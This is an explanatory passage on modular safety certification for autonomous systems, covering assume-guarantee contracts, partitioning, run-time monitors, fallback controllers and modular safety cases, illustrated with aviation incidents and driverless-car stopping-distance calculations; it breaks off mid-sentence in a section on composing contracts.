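# Modular Safety Certificates for Autonomous Systems and Run-Time Monitoring

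## Certification, modules and monitors: the basic ideas

An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. A modular safety certificate covers one part of the system, such as the perception software of a driverless car, and states what that part will do if certain conditions hold for the other parts and the surroundings. A run-time monitor observes the system during operation and reports whether a stated property holds, so engineers can use it to check some of those conditions. Interest in combining certificates and monitors goes back at least to the 2000s, mostly for a practical reason. Regulators have traditionally approved systems such as aircraft as finished wholes, but autonomous systems are usually changed again after they are finished.

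### What certification decides

Certification is a judgement by a responsible body that using a given system in a given setting carries acceptable risk. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, divides the basis for that judgement into claims, evidence and argument. The claims state which harms are at issue and how much risk of each is tolerable. The evidence consists of the results of tests, reviews and analyses. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claims. Certification does not prove that a system is safe. Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that the assessment is legal rather than scientific, and that a certified system is one the law can treat as safe enough.

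In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur in the operating life of an aircraft type. Engineers commonly read this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one explanation of the figure. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten ways to fail catastrophically, there are a hundred possible failure conditions, so each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

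*Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) puts the limit of accurate prediction or measurement for software-heavy systems at a failure rate of about 10⁻³. Certification therefore involves uncertainty about both how likely the bad outcome is and how far to trust the process that produced the estimate. For example, a certifier might be 95% confident that a shutdown system fails no more than once in ten thousand demands.

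Analysts cannot list every sequence of events that ends in an accident, so they look for hazards, which are conditions that could lead to or contribute to harm. A driverless car might have three modules: perception, which detects what is around the car; planning, which decides what the car should do; and braking. One hazard is that the car is heading towards a pedestrian too fast to stop in the distance left. A missed detection, a late decision or a weak brake could cause this. The hazard covers all three causes, so it is easier to search for than the exact circumstances of each crash. Removing a hazard can create new ones. For example, an automatic system that puts out fires in an aircraft's cargo hold can itself fail, so analysts must repeat the analysis with that system included.

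### Following a standard or arguing a case

An applicant can seek certification by showing that it followed a standard, in which a professional or regulatory body specifies the processes to use and the evidence to produce. DO-178B, the guideline for airborne software until its revision in 2012, has 66 objectives. All 66 apply to software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 28 apply to software at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives.

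This approach leaves the argument largely implicit, which causes trouble when methods change. One DO-178B objective requires engineers to derive tests from the requirements and use them to exercise the code's branches very thoroughly. Rushby finds three possible purposes for it: to test the code well, to force very detailed requirements, or to expose code that no requirement accounts for. An applicant who substitutes a newer technique might meet the first purpose and lose the other two without anyone noticing.

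In a safety case (also called an assurance case), the applicant writes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The authority or a delegated third party evaluates the reasoning as well as the test results. The applicant can tailor the case to the system and has more freedom to use new methods.

Neither approach has a perfect record. By 2011 nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, which is evidence in favor of the standards-based approach, although flight-control software later played a part in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Yet when researchers ran static analysis, an automated inspection of code, on avionics software at the two most critical levels, they found significant numbers of anomalies at both and no discernible difference between them, even though the higher level requires more testing. Rushby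 acknowledges that some suppliers may use the same development process for both. Safety cases make the argument for safety explicit, but the argument can still be bad. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

Aviation's safety record is probably due in large part to circumstances outside the standard. Passenger aircraft resemble one another, their generations come ten or twenty years apart, and a few experienced companies build their systems. Driverless vehicles have no such long, settled history on which to base a checklist, which favours the safety case. The first global rules for fully driverless vehicles use the safety case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

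### Why the whole system is a poor unit

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers. In 2007 it had no provision for certifying a software component, such as an operating system, separately from the aeroplane that used it. The usual justification is that safety is a property of the whole system. Rushby agrees, but does not think this rules out certifying components separately, since an authority could still judge the whole system using an argument built largely on separately certified parts.

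An autonomous system is hard to certify as a whole, partly because it keeps changing. Manufacturers send new software to vehicles over the air, and *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) lists the work each update requires: renewed validation, a search for newly introduced faults, requalification of the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) and fresh evidence. Learned components make this worse, because retraining a model or refreshing its data can alter the risks, and evidence about the old version may no longer apply. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats this as a constant problem for AI systems.

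In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that a one-time assessment before deployment is a poor basis for certifying such systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They argue that if an updated module still meets its interface with the others, only that module may need new assurance. If the update changes the meaning of the information passed between modules, several downstream claims may no longer hold. Their research agenda includes developing rules for deciding which claims still hold after an update.

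Supply chains are another difficulty. When much of a system is outsourced or bought off the shelf, even the company that assembles it, let alone an outside certifier, may not know everything inside it, so someone ends up vouching for parts they have not seen. A modular certificate at least gives that job to the supplier, who knows the part, and requires the supplier to write down what the part needs from the rest of the system.

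Conditions can also change after a system is approved. Fisher and colleagues observe that certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that analysts can identify beforehand and that stays the same over the system's life. A delivery robot breaks this assumption when it starts work in a new district or its sensors slowly drift out of calibration, even if its software is unchanged. Some systems also work with partners that their makers never tested. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of road vehicles that travel in platoons and fleets of cooperating robots. These may form new configurations while in use, so there may be no fixed system to submit for approval.

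### Modules and contracts

A module is a part of a system, or a whole system within a group, that engineers assure separately from the rest. An assumption is what its certificate takes for granted about other modules or the environment. A guarantee is what the module will do as long as its assumptions hold. The assumptions and the guarantee together make a contract. For the three-module car the contracts might run like this:

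| Module | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Visibility is adequate; the sensors are clean and correctly aimed | It reports every obstacle in the car's path in good time |
| Planning | Obstacle reports are complete and current; the brakes deliver what planning requests | It requests braking early enough to stop before any reported obstacle |
| Braking | Requests arrive intact; the tyres grip the road | It delivers the requested deceleration promptly |

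Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write a contract as a pair (*a*, *g*) of assumptions and a guarantee. A module fulfils the contract if *a* → *g*, that is, if *g* holds whenever *a* does. At any moment the contract is active if both hold, failed if *a* holds and *g* does not, or idle if *a* is false. An idle contract permits any behaviour, so a perception module that misses a pedestrian in thick fog endangers the pedestrian without breaking the contract in the table.

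The worked example is loosely based on Alice, a driverless car that the California Institute of Technology entered in a 2007 competition. Alice braked to give way to cars already waiting at an intersection. The braking tilted its laser sensors towards the ground, so it lost sight of the other cars for a moment. When Alice stopped, the sensors levelled out and detected the cars again, but the software registered them as new arrivals, and Alice drove into the intersection out of turn. If the perception module's contract had assumed only good visibility, and the day was clear, the contract counts as failed. The designers then have to ask whether the module was faulty or the contract left out a relevant condition, such as level sensors.

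Contracts also help in setting requirements. *Pacti* (2023) introduces a software tool for calculating with contracts. A case study in the paper starts from a safety contract for a whole vehicle and a contract for its control module, and derives what the object detector must guarantee.

All of this concerns models of a car until something ties the models to the road. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give that job to the assumptions. They distinguish an abstract guarantee *Ĝ*, which analysts establish for a model *m* and design-time material *x* such as training data, from an operational guarantee *G* about a real system *w* in its environment *e*. The link between the two is

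(*m*, *x* satisfy *Ĝ*) and (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x* satisfy *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* satisfy *G*).

If assumption *A* fails, a correct proof about the model may not establish anything about the car. The paper then examines which assumptions researchers state, using 423 collected from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Modelling assumptions made up 53.8% of the labels assigned, while sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare even where the system used one. The modules that are hardest to verify therefore tend to have the least detailed contracts.

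### Monitors and fallback controllers

A run-time monitor can address part of this gap. Design-time assurance has to rely on assumptions about how learned components will behave in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitors that calculate, during operation, how much confidence to place in those assumptions. In the example car, a monitor might estimate visibility and raise an alarm as fog closes in. Engineers can build such checks only for assumptions that have been stated explicitly.

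The system needs a way to respond when a monitor raises an alarm. Rushby notes that a violated assumption does not always mean danger, because the manoeuvre in progress may not depend on it, so sometimes a log entry is enough. In more serious cases, a simpler and more thoroughly verified fallback controller takes over to keep the system safe, usually with some loss of performance. This arrangement is called Simplex, after an architecture that the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered.

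A monitor can also check a module's output instead of its assumptions. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design of this type for driverless cars. A machine-learning layer drives the car while a conventional obstacle detector runs beside it, using laser measurements. Engineers can work out which obstacles this detector is certain to find, given their height and distance. If the learned layer misses a safety-critical obstacle that the detector has found, a safety layer overrides it and stops the car. The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. A full stop is also the only remedy, so the car may drive overcautiously even when the learned layer is working properly.

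### Two things called a certificate

A certificate usually means a record of a justified claim. It may be a written argument that an authority has accepted, or a machine-readable data structure. Conditional safety certificates are machine-readable. Schneider describes them as certifiable at design time and completed by checks during operation.

In control theory, a certificate is a mathematical function that proves a property of a system. The most important kind here is the barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the system. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the number might be the gap ahead minus the distance the car needs to stop. If the number starts positive, is negative in every unsafe state, and cannot go from positive to negative while the controller is in charge, then the car never reaches an unsafe state. Proving this does not require simulating every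 possible journey.

A barrier function establishes a property of a model of the car, the *Ĝ* in the formula of Li and colleagues. It cannot show that the real brakes match the modelled ones or that perception has measured the gap correctly. The reasons for believing those things belong in the written case, which includes the function as one piece of evidence among others. Either the function or the written case counts as a modular safety certificate if it covers one module and states the contract on which it holds.

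### When is the whole safe?

If each module is safe on its assumptions, when is the whole safe, and what can designers leave for a monitor to check?

In the example car, the planning contract assumes that obstacle reports are complete, and the perception contract guarantees that they are. The two contracts fit if both suppliers mean the same thing by an obstacle in the car's path. This also assumes that a crash in one module's software cannot corrupt another's memory, and that the modules do not affect each other physically in ways the contracts omit, as Alice's brakes affected its sensors.

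Other assumptions, such as clear air or a dry road, have no module to guarantee them, so they are the natural candidates for a monitor. But Zheng and colleagues caution that some properties depend on future events or on physical states that no sensor measures, and that others take too long to compute while the system is moving. Visibility is fairly easy to estimate while driving. Tyre grip is harder, because a car that has been cruising gently gives little sign of how much grip it has until it brakes hard.

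## When separately certified modules add up to a safe system

Each electronic function on an airliner, such as the autopilot, once had its own computer. The functions shared little except some data, so a fault in one rarely spread to another, and engineers could argue for the safety of each more or less independently. Around 2000, manufacturers were moving several functions onto one shared computer, which is cheaper and lets the functions work together more closely. Suppliers also hoped to certify software once and reuse the safety argument on other aircraft. Rushby's *Modular Certification* (2001) examines whether this reuse is justified, starting with an example where it isn't.

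### Concorde's tyres

Suppose one team certifies part of an aircraft in isolation, another team certifies the rest, and an authority tries to combine the two results at the interface. Rushby applies this approach to the tyres of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In normal operation the tyres touch the runway, and they give off heat inside the aircraft once the wheels retract. Engineers can derive from this that the tyres must be strong and durable, shed water, and bear the aircraft's weight through a long, fast take-off run. These requirements don't cover fuel, because tyres normally have no connection with it. In July 2000 a tyre burst as a Concorde was taking off from Paris, debris ruptured a fuel tank in the wing, and the aircraft crashed.

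Interfaces describe how parts interact when they work, but much of certification concerns what parts do to each other when they fail. A disintegrating tyre, for example, can hit whatever is nearby. The same tyre might not endanger the fuel tanks on an aircraft that has them elsewhere, so nobody could find the problem by studying the tyre alone. Fixing the problem on Concorde also meant changing several parts. FlightGlobal reported that before a Concorde could regain its certificate of airworthiness, the British and French authorities required changes that included self-sealing tank linings, tyres that would shed lighter pieces, and armour for the wiring in the undercarriage bay.

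Rushby finds this a compelling argument against modular certification in its general form. The argument still applies when the modules are restricted to software. For example, a thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, and nobody can certify its control software without considering what the reverser does to the aircraft.

His own proposal is narrower. Engineers certify the engine controller as part of a particular aircraft, using assumptions about the thrust reverser's software in place of the software itself. They certify the reverser's controller for the same aircraft the same way, using assumptions about the engine controller. They must then show that each program meets the assumptions used to certify the other, and that the two can safely share a computer.

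### Circular contracts

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and had used it to verify programs since the early 1980s. It looks circular, and sometimes the circularity does make it invalid. Let *p* be the guarantee of module X and *q* the guarantee of module Y. X's contract is *q* → *p*, and Y's is *p* → *q*. These contracts alone don't ensure that *p* and *q* hold when the modules run together, because both contracts are also satisfied when *p* and *q* are both false.

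Two driverless cars meet at a junction. Each maker has certified that its car will eventually cross if the other car does. If each car waits for the other to go first, neither ever crosses, but both contracts still hold because neither car's condition is met.

Other circular contracts are harmless. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows the difference with two small programs. One repeatedly copies the variable *d* into *c*, the other copies *c* into *d*, and both variables start at 0. Suppose the contracts are that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and the reverse. The programs satisfy these contracts, and when they run together, both variables stay at 0. Now suppose the contracts are that *c* eventually becomes 1 if *d* eventually does, and the reverse. The programs satisfy these contracts too, but neither variable ever becomes 1.

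The result depends on how a guarantee can fail. If *c* stops being 0, it does so at a particular moment, and whichever program changed its variable first would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held. Failing to become 1 has no such moment, and Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". In this field, a property that can fail only at a particular moment is called a safety property. An example is "the car never enters the junction while another car is in it". A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as the car getting across.

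For safety properties, induction over time repairs the circular argument. McMillan, in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, sets out the method: when proving one guarantee at time *t*, assume the other only up to time *t* − 1. The contracts become slightly stronger than plain implications:

- X: at every time *t*, if *q* has held at all earlier times, then *p* holds.
- Y: at every time *t*, if *p* has held at all earlier times, then *q* holds.

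At the first moment there are no earlier times, so the contracts' assumptions are met trivially and *p* and *q* both hold. If both have held at every time before *t*, the contracts guarantee that both hold at *t*. By induction, both always hold. In temporal logic, X's contract is ¬(*q* U ¬*p*), where U means "until". The formula says that *p* never fails at a time when *q* has held at every earlier time.

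The driverless car Alice's trouble with its sensors fits this pattern. Suppose perception guarantees complete reports as long as the car has not braked hard, and planning guarantees gentle braking as long as the reports have been complete. If the car starts with complete reports and no hard braking, each module's guarantee maintains the condition the other needs at the next step. McMillan's rule requires at least one time step of delay around every loop, so the argument fails if each module depends on what the other is doing at the same instant. A real contract would also need an assumption about events such as a child running into the road, which would force hard braking even if the reports were complete.

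Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, finds the same kind of loop in the Time-Triggered Architecture, a communication system for safety-critical computers. The computers' clocks stay synchronised only if the computers agree on which of them are working, and they can agree only if their clocks are synchronised. But each condition depends on the other having held in the previous round. Rushby and colleagues also used a theorem prover to check that McMillan's rule is sound for two components.

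McMillan wanted to extend the method to liveness, which needs some other source of order. His example is a processor whose units wait for one another's results. An instruction that produces a value always enters the processor at least one step before the instruction that uses it. He could therefore prove that instructions arriving at time *t* eventually get their inputs by assuming only that earlier instructions eventually finish. At the junction, a rule that the first car to arrive goes first would provide that order.

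A sound rule never proves anything false, but it may fail to prove something true. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) shows that several rules in use have this weakness, and supplies a stronger rule without it. In a 2002 talk, also called *Modular Certification*, Rushby judged that the weakness would probably not matter in practice. Namjoshi and Trefler are less sure, because their counterexamples are so simple. At worst, though, a supplier fails to prove that a safe combination is safe, which costs money but does not endanger anyone.

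### What failure adds

All this shows that modules work together as long as each one works, but a certifier also needs to know what happens when one fails. Rushby lists three ways the engine controller's failure could endanger the thrust reverser. The reverser's software might depend on the engine controller's data and have no backup. The engine controller might overwrite the reverser's memory or use up the processor's time. Or the engine itself might go out of control, and then the reverser may not be able to operate safely however good its software is.

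To deal with these dangers, the 2001 report adds two requirements to assume-guarantee reasoning: partitioning, and separate guarantees for normal and abnormal conditions.

Partitioning stops a failed module from disturbing another's memory, timing or communication. The platform has to enforce this separation because a failed module may not respect it. On a single processor, memory-protection hardware keeps each program out of the others' memory, and a scheduler limits each program's time. On a network, additional components control when or how often each computer may transmit, so that a faulty one cannot prevent the others from communicating (Rushby, 2011, *Composing Safe Systems*).

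Rushby (1999) explains in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* that partitioning removes only the extra danger that comes from sharing a processor. It does not protect a module from the failure of that processor, since a module with a processor to itself would face the same risk. Partitioning also saves work, because without it a fault in a minor program could disturb a critical one, and engineers would have to assure both to the critical standard.

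A module's normal guarantee applies when everything works. Its abnormal guarantees are weaker and rest on weaker assumptions about the neighbouring modules. An engine controller might normally guarantee accurate sensor data and, after a software failure, guarantee only that a mechanical backup will control the engine or shut it down. A failed module can still guarantee something because most modules have several parts, and partitioning between them lets some survive when others fail. Ideally, a function stays safe without any assumptions about its neighbours' software, which requires it to tolerate any output from them, including output that looks malicious.

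Engineers state which faults they allow for, both inside a module and in its neighbours, and then verify three properties:

- Safe function: under every allowed combination of faults, the module performs its own task safely. An engine controller, for instance, controls the engine safely.
- True guarantees: under the same combinations, the module delivers at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees.
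- Controlled failure: a fault in one module does not lead to a worse fault in another.

Rushby defines controlled failure precisely by assigning levels to both guarantees and the severity of internal faults. Normal guarantees are level 0, and weaker ones are level 1, level 2 and so on. If a module's internal faults are no worse than level *i*, and every module it interacts with delivers level *i* or better, then it must also deliver level *i* or better. A module that meets this condition also has true guarantees.

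### A failure contained and a failure that spreads

Take the driverless car with its three modules, and give each module three levels. The figures are invented.

| Level | Perception reports every obstacle within | Planning guarantees | Braking delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 m | The car can stop within the reported range, from up to 100 km/h | 7 m/s² |
| 1 | 40 m | The car can stop within the reported range, from a lower top speed | 4 m/s² |
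| 2 | No fixed distance | It orders an immediate stop | Whatever the brakes can still manage |

If the brakes take effect one second after an obstacle comes into range, a car moving at *v* metres per second with deceleration *a* needs *v* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. At level 0 that is 83 m, well inside the 100 m range.

The designers still have to choose the top speed for planning at level 1. At 50 km/h the car needs 38 m to stop, even with weak brakes. At 60 km/h it needs 51 m with weak brakes, although the 37 m it needs with full brakes looks acceptable. The next table traces the same failure through both designs, listing the levels of perception, planning and braking in that order.

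| Event | Top speed 50 km/h | Top speed 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A laser sensor fails | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Planning reduces the top speed | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Repeated late braking overheats the brakes | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Planning recalculates the stopping distance | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| An emergency stop tilts the sensors | Does not happen | 2, 2, 1 |

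At 50 km/h the failure goes no further than level 1. The car is slow, but it can still stop for anything it detects. At 60 km/h planning drops to level 2, which breaks the rule because planning has no internal fault and both its neighbours deliver level 1. Perception's second drop does not break the rule, because planning had already reached level 2. If an obstacle had come into range just before the emergency stop, the car would have hit it at about 34 km/h.

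The method is useful in practice because an engineer could have found this mistake by testing planning alone against level 1 neighbours, without thinking of overheated brakes. However, the method doesn't cover the change from one level to another. A car travelling at 100 km/h when the sensor fails takes about three seconds to slow to 50 km/h, and during that time planning has to rely on the last report that covered the full 100 m.

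Some common programming practices make cascading failures more likely. For example, if the perception module waits for the planning module to acknowledge each report, a crash in planning leaves perception waiting forever. Rushby follows the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in recommending interfaces that let data flow both ways but never let one module block another.

### The objection that safety belongs to the whole

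Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that safety is not a property of individual parts. In *Safety-III* (2026), she compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is safe only in the desert. "Safety depends on context, while reliability does not," she writes. If she is right, a module that its supplier has certified as reliable can still be dangerous in the system that uses it.

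In *Improving Hazard Analysis and Certification of Integrated Modular Avionics*, Fleming and Leveson argue that Rushby's approach to composing certified parts may violate the principle of emergence, which holds that some properties belong only to a whole. In one of their examples, some of the flaps on the front of a Boeing 747's wings retracted for about 23 seconds as it was lifting off. The pilots got stall warnings and did not know why, but kept the aircraft flying. False signals that thrust reversers had unlocked caused the retraction. The retraction logic worked as its designers intended, pulling the flaps in to keep the reversers' airflow from wearing out the panels.

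An analyst using Rushby's method would correctly ask what the flap logic should do if the reverser signal is wrong. But only someone thinking about the whole aircraft would see that retracting these flaps at lift-off is much worse than wearing them out.

Their other example involves no failure. A flap controller sends a signal meaning "flaps extended". This could mean that the flaps have left the fully retracted position, which happens almost at once, or that they have reached their first extended position, which may take five to ten seconds. It could also refer to the pilot's lever instead of the flaps. If the supplier switches from one meaning to another, the interface document may stay the same, because the signal's name and format have not changed. Partitioning does not help, since the signal is supposed to get through. A contract could catch the change, but only if it stated the signal's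 physical meaning.

Rushby's 1999 report describes a case that supports Leveson even more directly. On many airliners, the autothrottle controlled speed through engine thrust while the autopilot controlled the flight path through the aircraft's pitch. Each affected what the other controlled, so they kept disturbing each other, especially in turbulence. They ran on separate computers, the arrangement that partitioning is meant to imitate, but this didn't help because they interacted through the aircraft.

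Rushby concedes in *Modular Certification Research Activities* that he sees no way to deal with physical interactions without analysing the system as a whole. For the thrust reverser, that analysis yields rules such as no reverse thrust in flight, and no movement of the reverser's doors while the engine is above idle. These rules become part of each controller's definition of safe function, and engineers can then verify each controller separately. Hazard analysis therefore still covers the whole system, and only the checking of the software becomes modular. Leveson's objection rules out certifying tyres without considering the aircraft, but it does not rule out verifying controllers separately against rules derived from the whole system.

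The reply depends on the hazard analysis finding the interactions that matter, which no theorem guarantees. In Fleming and Leveson's procedure for finding them, analysts begin with hazards to the whole aircraft and map which controllers command which equipment. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. They also list every quantity that several controllers use and check that the controllers all use it in the same sense. In the flap example, the procedure reveals a danger that the reverser could start while the flaps are already in the path of its exhaust but do not yet count as extended.

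Automated tools can help find missing assumptions too. In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby analyses a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors perform the same calculation and a checker raises an alarm if their answers differ. He used a program to search for cases in which the pair gives a wrong answer without an alarm, added an assumption to rule out each case, and repeated the search until none remained. In one case, a faulty connection sends a different wrong input to each processor, and the two answers happen to match. Comparing the inputs as well as the answers fixes this, but the design still depends on the assumption that if both processors receive the same input, that input is correct.

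### Wrong data

Partitioning cannot enforce that last assumption. A faulty module behind a perfect partition can still perform its own function badly or send wrong data to neighbouring modules. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in this way in 1996. Its engineers had reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, and the new rocket's greater horizontal speed caused an arithmetic overflow in the unit. The backup unit had already failed for the same reason. The flight-control system then interpreted a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the booster nozzles as far as they would go. Rushby sees the underlying failure as the lack of a proper record of the reused unit's assumption about speed.

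Conventional software, such as a thrust reverser's controller, can check that its sensor data is recent and uncorrupted, and do something safe if it is not. Errors from a learned perception module are harder to guard against. When a neural network misses a pedestrian, its output can be recent, uncorrupted and identical to a correct report of an empty road. Comparing two copies of the network would not reveal the error, because both would produce the same output, as the self-checking pair does when given a bad input.

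Numbered levels do not solve this either. In the car example, perception drops to level 1 when something detects a failed sensor. But a network that misreads a scene may give no sign that anything is wrong, so planning carries on at level 0. If we cautiously assume that perception might report anything, planning can keep the car safe only by leaving it parked or by getting information about the road from another source, such as the conventional laser-based detector in the Synergistic Simplex design.

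## Safety cases built from modules and contracts

After settling a module's contract, a supplier must still convince an authority, with a written argument, that the module fulfils it. Engineers traditionally wrote one safety case for one fixed system. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, explains why this works poorly for shared aircraft computers. Engineers could argue that every possible arrangement of programs on processors is safe, but this costs too much for all but very small systems. Or they could argue for a single arrangement and write a new case whenever it changed. Kelly instead proposes dividing the safety case into modules that match those of the system as closely as possible.

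### Dividing the argument

Kelly's method extends Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents an argument as a diagram. Each claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe", has its own box, called a goal. Lines lead from each goal to the narrower claims or evidence that support it. Other boxes state the context in which the claim should hold, such as the operating temperature.

In the modular version, engineers mark some of an argument module's claims as public so that other modules can rely on them. A module that relies on a public claim repeats it as an "away goal", labelled with the name of the module that contains the supporting argument. For example, the top-level argument for a driverless car might cite public claims about perception, planning and braking. It would also need the claim that the three do not interfere with one another, which a separate argument about partitioning could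 support.

An argument module's interface lists its public claims, the claims it needs others to support, and its evidence and context. The interface must include context because two sound arguments can be incompatible. In one of Kelly's examples, one argument assumes an operating temperature of 10 to 20°C and another assumes 20 to 30°C. The conflict is subtler when one analysis treats two parts of a system as independent and a model elsewhere in the safety case shows that they are not.

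To combine two argument modules, engineers match the claims that need support with public claims, check that the contexts and evidence are consistent, and confirm that every cross-reference points to something that exists. Kelly proposed recording the result in a table. In 2006 a group of aerospace companies tried this on an aircraft system with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that the tables were hard to use, partly because they had no place to explain why one claim supported another.

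Their example shows why an explanation matters. The argument for some applications depends on the claim that they cannot communicate in unintended ways, and the argument for the computer platform includes a public claim about partitioning that seems to match. But a note further down in the platform's argument limits the partitioning claim to two particular partitions, so it does not cover an application running anywhere else.

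Fenn and colleagues replaced each table with a small argument that explains the match and brings together the relevant context from both sides. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) includes this device and calls it a contract module. "Link argument" is a less confusing name, since "contract" already has another meaning in this field. The standard also lets a supplier publish different interfaces to different customers, as long as every claim keeps its context. The same group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) gives protecting a supplier's intellectual property as one reason for this.

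### Can the car stop in time?

When contracts contain numbers, engineers can check some of the links by arithmetic. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its modules have these guarantees:

- Perception detects every obstacle while it is at least 60 m away, and reports it within 0.3 s.
- Planning requests full braking as soon as it receives a report.
- Braking delivers a deceleration of 6 m/s² within 0.2 s of a request.

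In the worst case, the car continues at full speed for 0.5 s and covers 10 m. It then needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m to stop. The total is 43.3 m, which is under 60 m, so the contracts compose to guarantee that the car stops before the obstacle.

If the road is wet and the tyres allow a deceleration of only 3 m/s², braking takes 66.7 m and the total stopping distance rises to 76.7 m, so the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The braking distance alone is more than 60 m, so faster electronics would not prevent the collision, but driving more slowly would. To stop in time, the car needs a speed *v* that satisfies 0.5*v* + *v*²/6 ≤ 60, which allows up to about 17.5 m/s (63 km/h).

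The brake supplier can control how hard the brakes grip the discs, but the car's deceleration also depends on how well the tyres grip the road. The guarantee of 6 m/s² therefore assumes enough road friction, which no module can guarantee. This is the assumption left open at design time, and it becomes an assumption of the whole car. At 20 m/s the car needs a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², since 10 + 200/4 = 60.

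The designers could restrict the car to dry roads, or limit its speed to 17.5 m/s everywhere, which would still be too fast for ice. They could also use a monitor to estimate friction while the car drives.

### One argument per module and one per link

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, give a rule for deciding which argument modules a safety case needs. Both work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. In their method, engineers first write the contracts and map which guarantees and assumptions support which other assumptions. The safety case then has one argument module for each component, one for the whole system, and one for each link in that map.

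A component's argument shows that its guarantee holds if the assumptions in its contract do. A link argument shows that a guarantee, or an assumption made about the whole system, is strong enough to support an assumption elsewhere. In the example car, the brake engineers argue that the brakes deliver 6 m/s² if the road has enough friction. The argument for the whole car contains the stopping calculation, and one link argument connects the brakes' guarantee to the braking figure in that calculation. Another connects the car's assumption about road friction to the brakes' assumption about road friction.

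McGeorge and Glomsrud take their contract theory almost unchanged from *Product-line assurance cases from contract-based design* (Gallina, Nešić and Nyberg, 2021), which deals with families of similar products. *Constructing Product-Line Safety Cases from Contract-Based Specifications* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2019) had already applied an earlier version to a simplified system from the truck maker Scania. The argument templates in the 2021 paper use the vocabulary of contract theory, which few brake or hull engineers know. In the DNV version, only the people who draw the map need the theory, and everyone else gets a list of assumptions and a claim to show.

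In the theory of Nešić and colleagues, a component's guarantee directly supports the guarantee of the whole system. The DNV method of McGeorge and Glomsrud inserts an assumption between the two. For example, the argument for the whole car might assume only that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² within 0.3 s, which gives a stopping distance of 52 m. The link argument then only has to show that the brakes' guarantee of 6 m/s² within 0.2 s satisfies that assumption.

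Suppose the manufacturer switches to brakes that deliver 5.5 m/s² within 0.25 s. The new brakes need their own argument and the link argument needs new numbers, but the argument for the whole car stays the same. Without the extra assumption, that argument would depend directly on the old brakes' guarantee, so someone would have to recheck it.

How well this works depends on the figures in the assumption. Brakes that deliver 4.5 m/s² within 0.2 s would stop the car in 54.4 m, which is safe, but they fail the link because the assumption requires at least 5 m/s². The engineers would have to reopen the argument for the whole car to establish that these brakes are safe. Kelly recommends that a module's assumptions specify the minimum acceptable values rather than the ideal ones. This lets more replacement parts pass, but it leaves less margin if one of the other figures is wrong.

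### Calculating with contracts

Checking a link is a simple case of refinement, the relation that tells engineers when one contract can stand in for another. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, define it for a contract with assumptions *A* and guarantee *G*. It refines a contract with assumptions *A*′ and guarantee *G*′ if both of these hold:

- *A*′ ⇒ *A*
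- (*G* or not *A*) ⇒ (*G*′ or not *A*′)

The first condition means that the new module works wherever the old one did. The second means that it guarantees at least as much, given that a contract guarantees nothing when its assumptions fail. Stronger brakes normally refine weaker ones, but they fail the first condition if they work only above freezing and the old ones had no such limit.

Composition calculates the contract of two modules working together. The pair has to fulfil both contracts, and its assumptions are

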